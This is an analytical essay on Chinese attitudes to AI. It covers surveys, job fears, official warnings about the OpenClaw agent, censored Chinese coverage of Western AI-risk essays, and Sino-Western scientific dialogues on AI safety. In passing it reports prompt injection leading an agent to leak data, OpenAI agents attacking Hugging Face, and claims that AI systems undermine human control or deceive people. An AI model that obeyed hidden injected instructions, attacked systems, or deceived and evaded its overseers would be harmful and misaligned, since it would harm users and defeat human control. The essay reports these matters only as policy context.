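Some respondents may also agree with almost any statement a survey gives them. In Edelman's survey, 85% of Chinese respondents who trust AI agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48% of those who trust it in the United States. People can trust a technology and still feel forced to use it, particularly at work. But Chinese respondents also gave friends, scientists and chief executives nearly identical marks for honesty about AI, between 83% and 88%, which looks partly like a habit of giving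 high scores. That habit would inflate both hopes and fears. In KPMG's survey, 58% of Chinese respondents were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, although China has no competitive national elections.

These errors could shrink the gap between China and the United States, but they are unlikely to close it. Only 10% of Edelman's Chinese respondents rejected the growing use of AI, and even if the true figure were 30%, it would still be well below the American one.

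The surveys are also getting old. KPMG did most of its fieldwork before DeepSeek released R1, and Edelman did its own nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither survey can show whether that attack frightened people in China.

### Fear of losing jobs

Worry about employment has risen faster than the surveys can show. In spring 2026, Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* described a ranking exercise that he had run twice with about a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community. They ranked seven risks by how much each would concern them over the coming decade. The effect on jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, when it was almost tied with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk.

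Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and it covered a dozen policy insiders rather than the public. He thinks the result is worth reporting because it matches what he sees in official documents, state media and ordinary conversation. It also indicates that catastrophic risk is far from the top of the list, even for people who work on AI policy.

He traces the change partly to Wuhan. In 2024 Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service there, and in late June a local taxi company published a letter about its drivers' falling income. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but people picked up on its charge that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A rice bowl is the usual Chinese metaphor for a livelihood. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic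 on social media.

Several influential people in AI policy independently told Sheehan that this episode had changed official thinking, an effect he finds disproportionate for a short online quarrel. One person told him that taxi drivers had also organised a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan could find no trace of it. It may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence. If it happened, it would explain much of the official reaction, because the party is especially alert to collective action over economic grievances.

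After the lockdowns ended in late 2022, the promised recovery never fully reached ordinary wage earners, young people struggled to find work, and employers cut pay. Many people responded by learning to use AI as quickly as they could. The writer Poe Zhao, whom Sheehan quotes, thinks the apparent popular enthusiasm for new AI tools is closer to "career panic". If he is right, a survey that treats use of AI as a sign of optimism will count some frightened people as optimists.

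Official language about AI and jobs changed within about a year. Version 1.0 of TC260's safety framework, from 2024, said only that AI was transforming traditional views on employment. Version 2.0 described "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The state's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of the risk to jobs, and a voluntary national standard with guidance on how to do them followed a couple of months later. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promised to deal with AI's effect on employment.

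Officials also worry about public anxiety over AI. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, ran an article saying that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable. The article told companies not to exaggerate their products' abilities, and told online platforms to stop promoting content that says people without AI skills will fall behind. *People's Daily* published a commentary on why AI is not taking people's jobs. It mostly recommended education and lifelong learning, and did not propose redistributing money.

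Beijing's labour authorities publicised a dismissed worker's arbitration case, in which the arbitrator ruled that a company cannot lawfully fire someone merely because AI can do the job. The arbitrator reasoned that a company chooses to adopt AI and so must carry the risk of that choice. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow the transition and gain time. He doubts that companies with many competitors could keep workers whose jobs they have already automated.

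### How a warning spreads

In early 2026 large numbers of Chinese users began running OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers or on rented cloud servers. The warnings that followed show how official concern about AI reaches people who do not read standards documents. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which Concordia AI publishes, traced the sequence:

- On 5 February a vulnerability database under the industry ministry warned that some versions of OpenClaw carried "relatively high security risks".
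- In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about malicious plugins, known flaws, agents that misunderstand their users, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page trick the agent into leaking data.
- A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the users' joke that running the agent is like raising a lobster. It warned that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

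Both March warnings reached well beyond specialists. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times, and the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" got over a million views on the social network RedNote. According to openDemocracy, more than 600 million people in China use generative AI, so a million views on one platform is modest. But forwarding takes a little more effort than viewing, and 100,000 forwards suggest that many people thought their friends or colleagues needed to know about the warning.

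The warnings had the advantage of concerning a product people already used and a harm they could picture, such as losing their data, with a remedy they could apply that evening. The spy ministry also took the title of its warning from a joke users were making. The agencies taught people to run the agent more safely, and none told them to give it up. TC260 drafted a guide covering everything from installation to removal.

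A warning about a future model escaping human control would have none of these advantages, since ordinary users can do nothing about such a model. But the episode shows that state bodies can draw many people's attention to an AI risk within days, and that censorship and official enthusiasm for AI do not keep the subject from the public. It does not show whether anyone changed their settings.

### Why Chinese respondents are so optimistic

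The most common explanation is China's recent experience of economic growth. Between 1980 and 2020, output per person rose 25-fold in China and doubled in the United States. Sheehan thinks officials, and probably many ordinary people, concluded from those years that disruption makes most people better off as long as the economy keeps growing. The openDemocracy essay describes meeting middle-aged technology entrepreneurs who remembered hunger and eating meat once a year.

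Edelman found that trust in AI barely varies with age in China, where 88% of people aged 18 to 34 trust it and 86% of those over 55 do, compared with 40% and 23% in the US. This suggests that memories of poverty are not the main cause of Chinese optimism. If they were, older people should be more positive than the young, who missed the worst years and now face a poor job market. Growth could still matter by cancelling the scepticism that comes with age elsewhere. That explanation also fits the regional pattern, since Stanford HAI puts Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia among the most optimistic countries too.

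Fear of national backwardness is a more specifically Chinese explanation. Chinese schoolchildren learn a saying that backward countries get beaten, and an openDemocracy essay connects today's attitudes to the Opium Wars, when foreign powers plundered a China that had been slow to industrialise. This is the essayist's interpretation, drawn from travel, history and science fiction rather than survey data. It also does little to explain why people in Malaysia feel much the same about AI. It explains more convincingly why a slowdown would seem dangerous to many Chinese people than why they find AI exciting.

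Media control influences which dangers people hear about. State media have been trying to calm fears about jobs, and short-video platforms have told viewers for more than a year that learning an AI tool leads to a well-paid career. But censors let the quarrel about robotaxis trend, and *People's Daily* carried the OpenClaw warning. Media control probably explains which AI risks Chinese people worry about better than it explains why so little hostility exists. People hear plenty about fraud, leaks and faulty software, but they hear much less criticism of the government's own use of AI.

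Trust in regulation is also plausible, because developers in China must label AI-generated content and file their models with the regulator. However, knowledge of these rules cannot fully explain that trust. In the KPMG study, 69% of Chinese respondents thought the safeguards were sufficient, but only 49% were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore approve of the safeguards without knowing of any such rules. These respondents seem to trust institutions in general and assume that someone is managing the risks.

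Another, less discussed reason for Chinese optimism may be that people expect less of AI. According to the openDemocracy essay, China is about a year behind the United States in AI hype, and most Chinese people do not feel that human-level general AI is imminent. People who think of AI as another smartphone have no particular reason to fear losing control of it. If the essay is right, Chinese optimism is partly an opinion about a weaker technology than the one Amodei wants to slow down, and it could change quickly if expectations did.

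Growth and general trust in institutions are the explanations with the most evidence. Neither would make people hostile to slowing frontier AI as such. A public that trusts its institutions might well accept a slowdown if those institutions recommended it.

### What public opinion could do to a slowdown

Chinese leaders watch public opinion closely, even though they do not face competitive elections. Sheehan points out that a strict censorship system also shows officials in detail what makes people angry or afraid. A viral magazine story helped shape China's first AI regulation, and online arguments about face-swapping apps first got the party interested in deepfakes. The party's claim to rule rests largely on rising living standards, so it has reason to fear both losing jobs to AI and falling behind in a technology that creates growth.

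The aftermath of Wuhan suggests that this influence is limited. Public anger led to assessments and made officials take job losses seriously, but robotaxis kept spreading to other Chinese cities.

Ordinary users would hardly notice a slowdown at the frontier. If Alibaba had to observe the waiting period that Amodei proposes for American companies, people would still have the apps they use now. The greater danger for Chinese leaders is that a slowdown could look like surrender if it seemed to come from Washington, because many people regard the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes for succeeding despite American restrictions. But the leaders control the main newspapers and could present the same measure as a Chinese initiative, and the public's high trust in institutions and scientists suggests that many people would accept it.

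So public opinion probably leaves China's leaders free to slow frontier AI development but gives them little reason to. Public pressure is most likely to come from fear of job losses, and it would mainly be for slower layoffs. A company could obey every ruling against replacing workers with AI without slowing the training of its next model. Anxious workers may even speed up AI adoption, as the rush to learn OpenClaw suggests.

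## How Western writing on AI risk reaches Chinese readers

Western essays about the dangers of advanced AI often reach Chinese readers within a day of publication. WeChat accounts, financial news sites and discussion forums carry most of them, and state media take little part. The editors who pass them on usually report the risks accurately but leave out much of the passages about China. A Chinese reader can therefore be familiar with an American author's fears about AI without knowing that he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

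### The first days of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, depicts American and Chinese companies racing each other to superintelligence. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, examines nine Chinese items about the scenario that appeared in the days after its release.

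AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, published an article on the scenario less than a day after it came out. Sina Finance and The Paper, a state media outlet, then ran the article too. According to its headline, the doomsday timeline had arrived and humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The editors reduced the scenario to eight dated steps, none of which mentions China. Their timeline leaves out mid-2026, when China, in the original, realizes how important human-level AI is.

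Several Chinese items described the scenario as 76 pages long, although it has 71. The writers had evidently copied from one another, and omissions can spread the same way. If AI Era leaves China out, writers who work from its article will leave China out too, without deciding to.

The more faithful versions had hardly any readers. The only full Chinese translation in the study, apparently by Google's Gemini model, had 105 views. One blogger called the scenario science fiction, which let him retell the race, the theft of American models and even the parts about Taiwan, but his post had only 24 views two weeks later. Another wrote about the race but thinly disguised China as "East Big" (东大).

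Cuts sometimes removed the safety argument as well. An account on the video site Bilibili posted only the first four parts of a subtitled interview with two people behind the scenario. The missing parts included "Race with China" and "Misalignment", which is about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were better informed. A thread about the scenario drew about 155,000 views in its first two weeks, and many contributors had apparently read the English original. They debated how hard it would be to control the AI systems it described and objected to what they saw as hostility to China. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by his figure, 28% of OpenAI's people were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. Readers formed these suspicions without prompting from an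 official newspaper.

### How much coverage four essays received

The broadest study is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026). Calvin Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical, with two years of training in Cantonese and written Chinese. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that all predict superintelligence within a few years.

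| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely readership | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner) | America should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | None |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | A state-backed think tank |
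| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and others) | A US-China race could end in loss of control | Over 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) | Powerful AI brings five kinds of risk, and each has defences | Over 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The threads on Zhihu had the most views, with nearly 200,000 for those on *AI 2027* and nearly 280,000 for those on *The Adolescence of Technology*. A reader who opened three articles may be counted three times. Even a million readers would be a tiny part of the Chinese public, but this is the part most likely to include people who build models or advise on policy.

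Editors considered more than a text's importance to safety. *Situational Awareness* received a second round of coverage about a year after publication because its author's hedge fund had done well. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mainly about deterrence between the United States and China, received the fewest articles. Duff thinks its subject was more sensitive, and also less interesting to readers who wanted to know what AI would do to the world.

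Duff classified 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. He describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports. An editor who summarises an alarming essay without comment may agree with it or may only want to attract readers. A source could also stay neutral more easily if it had removed the essay's attack on the Chinese government.

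Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18%, or about four articles, for Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. If each source covered a single essay, about half of the articles on the other two essays mentioned competition. *The Adolescence of Technology* is the outlier, probably in part because of its structure. The race is the plot of *AI 2027*, so it is hard to leave out of a summary. *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses China mainly under one of its five risks, so a short summary can omit it without any political motive.

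Measuring how much of the silence is political would require counting how often Western journalists also left China out of their summaries of the same essays. A reader of the LessWrong study suggested this comparison for *AI 2027*, but Duff's study does not include one.

Duff's results also depend on one person's judgment of what counts as neutral, and on four essays he chose because they bear on the safety of advanced AI. Chinese editors might treat a technical paper or a petition differently. View counts show that people opened an article, not that they believed it. Duff published in May 2026, before the coverage of the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's September essay. He concluded that the Chinese state had no coherent story about transformative AI and that coverage was not systematically political. *Global Times* and CCTV attacked Anthropic less than four months later, so his second conclusion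 may already be out of date.

### What editors removed from Amodei's essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The next day AI Era posted an excited summary that compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he campaigns to keep advanced chips from China.

Other outlets changed Amodei's words. Duff found a translation by a Chinese headhunting firm that replaced "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities", which turns an accusation against one party into a general remark about governments. In a summary, the outlet 硅星GenAI discussed "misuse for seizing power" without saying who might do this. Duff counts this as softening too, but the phrase is close to one of Amodei's own, and the omission may have been careless rather than deliberate.

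The most thorough cuts were in *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), an almost complete translation of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news company. The original lists the actors Amodei worries about "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, democracies, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Wallstreetcn kept the words about severity but removed the party, so democracies appear to be his greatest worry. The text below the list then recommends arming democracies against autocracies, which must have confused some readers.

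In the missing paragraph, Amodei writes that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that its government already uses AI for surveillance, including in the repression of Uyghurs. He calls it an existential imperative to stop the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead. He also writes that he has no animus toward China and admires the Chinese people, who he thinks would suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

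Duff reports that the rest of the essay remained intact, but an English version of Wallstreetcn's text on the Longport website suggests that the editors removed more. It lacks an item on AI surveillance, a remark about TikTok as party propaganda, and two sentences against selling chips to the party. This version seems to have been machine-translated from Chinese, which could explain some of the gaps. But the surveillance item looks deliberately cut, because it ends with a comparison to the CCP. Without it, the text still refers to three strategies for seizing power, although only two remain, and later mentions surveillance as an item on the list.

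The editors' choice of what to keep is equally odd. They kept the claims that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that America has no reason to help China's AI industry catch up. They also kept passages about defending Taiwan, using intelligence services to weaken authoritarian regimes from within, and the possibility that dictatorship will become an unacceptable form of government. These passages are hardly milder than the ones they cut. The editors seem to have removed the party's name and direct accusations but kept the surrounding argument.

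An attentive reader could therefore work out where Amodei stands. Most people, though, probably read only Wallstreetcn's introduction, which presents the essay as a warning to investors. The introduction praises chip export controls as a simple and effective measure against the misuse of AI, without naming the country they target.

### Why they cut

The cuts are most likely self-censorship. If the state had ordered them, it would probably also have blocked the English originals, but these remain open to readers in mainland China. The *AI 2027* website is accessible there without special software, even though it includes a scenario about a coup against the party. The cuts also vary a great deal between outlets, and some writers mention China openly, which would be unlikely if they were all following one instruction.

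The censorship system gives editors good reason to cut material without being told to. According to the Carnegie Endowment, software flags potentially sensitive material and human reviewers make the final judgment, particularly in ambiguous cases. An editor cannot know in advance how a reviewer will judge a paragraph about the party, and losing an account with millions of followers could end the business, so it is safer to delete the paragraph. This would also explain why the frankest retellings of *AI 2027* were on small blogs, whose writers had less to lose and attracted less attention.

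Duff adds that readers of technology news care more about new capabilities than about geopolitics, which could account for many of the short summaries. It can't explain why an editor would translate almost all of a 19,000-word essay but drop the paragraph on the Communist Party, or why a headhunting firm would put "large state entities" in its place.

The state may still have given instructions in particular cases, especially at The Paper, where editors work closer to the authorities. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* leaves open whether the cautious author, an editor or someone higher up decided to leave China out of the timeline. It also suggests that if Chinese leaders came to regard human-level AI as an urgent matter of national security, the change would be detectable, because censors would probably start blocking foreign forecasts and Chinese commentators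 would begin to sound alike.

### What the omissions do to an author's reputation

The cuts help the argument about risk reach Chinese readers. A large outlet would be unlikely to publish a call to stop the Communist Party from leading in AI, so without the cuts many readers would not have seen Amodei's argument at all. The cuts also let readers think about loss of control without first deciding how they felt about an American who regards their government as a threat. Judging by the comments about *AI 2027* on Zhihu, many would otherwise have spent their time on how they felt about him.

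Chinese editors cut Amodei's position on China from the Chinese versions of his writing, which became a disadvantage when official outlets attacked him in September 2026. Some of his Chinese readers were probably learning about that position for the first time, and they heard it from his critics, without his explanation that he bears the country no ill will. They might well feel that he had hidden his real purpose behind talk of safety, although he had stated it plainly.

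Nobody has measured how many people this applies to. Those who read Wallstreetcn's full translation closely, or followed the arguments on Zhihu, could have learned about the rivalry with China. But Duff's figure of 18% suggests that most articles about the essay didn't mention it.

### From readers to regulations

Duff thinks this readership could influence policy, and bases the idea on Matt Sheehan's research into how China makes its AI rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

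1. **Events.** A new technology, business model or public grievance creates a problem.
2. **Xi Jinping and party ideology.** They determine whether it counts as a problem and which answers are acceptable.
3. **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists, AI scientists and company lobbyists argue about what to do.
4. **The bureaucracy.** Ministries and party bodies compete for control of the issue and write the rules.

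Ideas move in both directions between these layers. Xi sets the general direction, and no official will contradict his stated wishes, but as of 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) credits mid-level bureaucrats, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies with most of the work on these rules.

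The rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) show how much influence such people can have. Between 2017 and 2019 the party came to see deepfakes as a major threat to its control of information. The word became politically toxic, a problem for companies that wanted to sell products based on the same technology. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, began to promote a blander technical term, "deep synthesis" (深度合成). Others adopted it, and in January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration used it in a draft regulation. The final version, which two ministries also signed, came out that November and kept the term.

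Like other providers of deep synthesis, Tencent still had to label its content, register users under their real names and file its algorithms with the government. The party had decided that the technology was dangerous before Tencent influenced how officials described it.

A Western essay could have a similar influence by giving officials a concept or a remedy for something that already worries them. Chinese policy analysts do look abroad for such help. While working on the early rules, they hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act and found its slow progress a handicap. But the initial push has usually come from inside China. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces protections for delivery workers to the workers and to the journalists and academics who documented their conditions. Duff does not trace any Chinese rule to one of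 his four essays, so his claim about influence on policy remains a plausible guess.

There may also be less room for debate now than in 2023. Sheehan found discussion of AI rules unusually lively that year, perhaps because the subject was technical and new, and noted that limits on debate tighten as an issue becomes politically sensitive. Since then, the minister of state security has described AI as a threat to China's political security.

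Duff also expects diplomats to save time, because Chinese participants in AI talks will already know the basic arguments about risk. This is probably true of scientists and engineers, but less certain for the foreign-affairs officials Beijing sent to Geneva in 2024, who may never have read AI Era.

### How Fudan University presented Anthropic's proposal

Academics add a judgment that the technology press tends to leave out. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Two weeks later, five researchers at CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, responded with *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, which also appeared on WeChat.

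The Fudan researchers' summary is mostly accurate. They reproduce Anthropic's main evidence, including the share of its code that Claude writes and the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. They explain that Anthropic wanted leading laboratories in several countries to act together under verification, and that both the United States and China would have to take part. But they overstate the request by describing it as a call on laboratories to slow down or pause, when Anthropic wanted the option of a slowdown to exist. They quote the original wording only near the end.

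Most of the article is about Anthropic's motives. The researchers point out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the report came out, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. They suggest that a reputation for safety helps to justify that valuation, and that evidence of dangerous capabilities also advertises the product. They note that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and cite reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations.

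The work for the intelligence service is the most damaging of these points, since it concerns what the company does. The date of the listing is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic had been warning about AI for years, as the researchers describe, and almost any important date in its history would have fallen close to some warning. Amodei's decision not to sign the 2023 call for a pause also proves little, since he regards that pause as premature.

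Nearly all the critics cited in the article are Western. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI calls the company's approach "fear-based marketing". The researcher Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, doubt that recursive self-improvement is close. To question Anthropic's sincerity, the Fudan researchers could use arguments that its American rivals and critics had already made in public.

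The English version of the article also leaves out what might have been its best argument for a Chinese audience, that Amodei has campaigned for chip controls against China and described the Communist Party as a threat. It questions his sincerity on the basis of money and military contracts, so a Chinese reader would not have learned what he thinks of China even from this hostile account.

The same centre was less critical of a report that did not come from a company. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a short notice from February 2026, introduces a report on AI risks by more than 100 experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It mentions his Turing Award and the involvement of over 30 countries and international organisations, and does not question anyone's motives.

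## Scientists and foreign prestige figures in the Chinese debate

Researchers at Fudan's AI governance centre questioned Anthropic's motives but not Yoshua Bengio's, which suggests that the source of a warning matters in China. The comparison is imperfect because the two reports asked for different things. Bengio's report makes no specific policy recommendations, as China Daily pointed out, while Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause. But famous foreign scientists have had a friendly reception in China for several years, even when they said that AI might wipe out humanity. They usually reach officials through a few Chinese colleagues who have international reputations and also advise the state.

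### What a famous outsider can change

A prestige figure is someone whose standing, rather than office, leads people to pay attention to a claim. Such a person may simply draw attention to an argument that people would otherwise ignore. If so, Chinese coverage of a foreign figure's visit should repeat the visitor's argument as well as report the visit, and more people should discuss the argument afterwards. Real visits do not show how readers would respond to the same warning from someone else, so the best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned Chinese readers to see it under a foreign laureate's name, a Chinese scientist's name or no name.

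An outsider can also make it safer for Chinese insiders to speak up. A professor in Beijing who warns that AI could escape human control may look alarmist, or unhelpful to a government that wants growth, but this risk is smaller if a Nobel laureate has just said the same. Signs of this effect would be insiders who speak up for the first time after a visit, cite the visitor, or put the visitor's ideas into Chinese documents.

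A famous guest also benefits the host by lending recognition to a Chinese institution or event. Evidence of this would be official reports that emphasize the guest's presence and his agreement with Chinese policy but give little space to what he came to say. This recognition is useful to the government whether or not anyone in it shares the guest's fears.

### What the International Dialogues asked for

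Since October 2023, Western and Chinese scientists have met five times in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and have signed a joint statement each time. Bengio started the series with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The table follows the organisers' own summaries in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

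| Dialogue | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can autonomously copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or help build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on verification |
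| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body can verify, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint action by states against the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

None of these summaries mentions a general slowdown. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces the Oxford text, which does include a call for governments to "rein in reckless competition". Vice Premier Ding used almost the same phrase at Davos fifteen months later, but the phrase is common and his words were translated.

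The Beijing statement goes furthest. It would forbid recursive self-improvement, at least without human involvement, whereas Amodei would only make companies wait between steps. The statement's signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The scientists presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who, according to IDAIS, expressed enthusiasm. The organisers had an interest in reporting enthusiasm, and it committed the officials to nothing. Still, the officials evidently didn't treat a proposed limit on AI development as an attack on China when Chinese and foreign scientists presented it together and nobody was asking them to accept an American lead.

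The Venice statement added a way to enforce such limits. In the version printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, and states could make market access depend on compliance. Beijing would find independent auditing by foreigners harder to accept than the principle itself, and there is no sign that it took up this part.

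A signature can also be a poor guide to what the signatory's institution does. Two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the Shanghai statement, which states that some AI systems already show a propensity to undermine human control. Yet by then, CAICT's own safety benchmark had stopped reporting on power-seeking.

By 2026 the scientists were putting misuse first. The London statement warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state, and described loss of control as a later challenge. New models with strong hacking abilities probably explain most of this change. The change also suits the Chinese government, which has long worried more readily about hostile users than about rogue machines. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting,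 names Bengio first in its headline, where the only risk mentioned is AI-driven attacks. It appeared more than five weeks after the meeting, on the website of an institute whose founder had helped to convene it, so it is better evidence of how Tsinghua uses foreign names than of public interest.

### Hinton and Bengio in Shanghai

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, apparently made his first visit to China in July 2025. He attended the Dialogue in Shanghai and then spoke at the World AI Conference, the country's main AI event. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, as well as a vice minister of science and technology.

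Chinese business and technology media did report Hinton's argument. Yicai Global put the danger in its headline, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, and TMTPost cited his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Both also explained his proposal for an international coalition of safety institutes, which would study how to train AI to be benevolent and keep this research separate from efforts to make AI more intelligent. Each country could do its own research and share the results. Hinton thinks all countries want to prevent an AI takeover, whatever else divides them.

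Hinton's proposal was unusually easy for China to like because no country would have to slow down, open its best models to rivals or give up chips. A warm reception for it is therefore weak evidence of how the same audience would have received a request for a pause, even from him.

The official accounts of Hinton's meetings during his visit to Shanghai were blander. In the report on the meeting with Chen, the foreign guests say that AI's "opportunities come with challenges". In the ministry's account, Hinton says that AI poses safety risks and "must remain under human control", close to the wording the Chinese state has used since 2021. Neither account names a specific risk, so someone who read only these would think that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, agreed with the government. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in private, since he talked about it so much in his public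 speeches.

The conference also let a new Chinese institution with hardly any record of its own present itself alongside Hinton and other leading figures in the field. The China AI Safety and Development Association, then five months old, organised the first plenary in the conference's history to focus on AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and two other Turing Award winners took part. At the same session, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission became the first official to confirm publicly that the government supported the association.

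Bengio has been a more regular guest. In July 2024 he spoke at a forum on frontier safety that Concordia AI held at the conference, and he gave a keynote there in 2025. He has also been a more awkward guest, because he has warned that releasing the weights of ever more powerful models could be catastrophic, while Chinese companies lead the world in open models and the state is proud of it. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, contradicted him on this point in Paris in February 2025. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes it easier to find faults. Bengio was still on the conference programme that July.

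State media have used his milder remarks. China Daily's article on the 2026 safety report quoted him as saying that the pace of progress raises "daunting challenges" but that working with so many experts had left him hopeful.

### What the Chinese scientists believe

Most of the statements examined in Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and often come from speeches to purely Chinese audiences. The essay therefore rejects some foreign readers' suspicion that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk mainly for foreign audiences. It finds it more plausible that some scientists may comment on AI safety to place themselves among a global class of farsighted technical thinkers, particularly if they took up the subject recently and have little to say about it. If so, Hinton and Bengio have influenced these scientists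 by making the subject respectable.

The scientists disagree about the danger itself. Yao has given some of the starkest warnings, telling the World AI Conference in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." A year later, according to MIRI, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. These warnings have not hurt his standing. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI, and Xi Jinping sent him a public letter in 2024 praising his scientific work.

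Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also believes AI could cause human extinction. He said so to the UN Security Council in July 2023, and *Global Times* published his speech. But he thinks today's systems process information without understanding anything, and that people will be harmed if they believe otherwise and let these systems make decisions for them. He is also more hopeful about superintelligence than most of his Western co-signatories. He thinks it could be "super altruistic" if people become kinder to other species and so give it a better example to learn from.

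Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the most interested in engineering. He proposes a "45-degree law", named after the line on a graph along which safety and capability rise equally fast. Taken literally, the law would limit the pace of development, because a developer whose safety research stalled could stay on the line only by holding back capability. Zhou has not drawn that conclusion in public, and neither did Huo when praising the law at the 2025 plenary as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. A Chinese official who one day wants to justify a slowdown without borrowing from Anthropic may find it the most convenient idea available.

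Some doubt that anyone can follow Zhou's law. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, sees a built-in conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine that becomes more intelligent needs some freedom. Zeng has suggested that mathematically guaranteed safety may be impossible, based on Gödel's and Turing's theorems about the limits of proof. Logogram notes that the training of Zhou's flagship safe model, SafeWork-R1, does not obviously differ from that of other models. But Zhou's laboratory also produces some of China's best tests for dangerous capabilities.

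Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, is an example of a Chinese scientist who supported a pause and then drifted away from it. He signed the 2023 open letter, and in a mid-2025 interview he even credited it with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in between. In the same interview he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He now preferred a remedy that lets development continue, though he had not renounced the letter.

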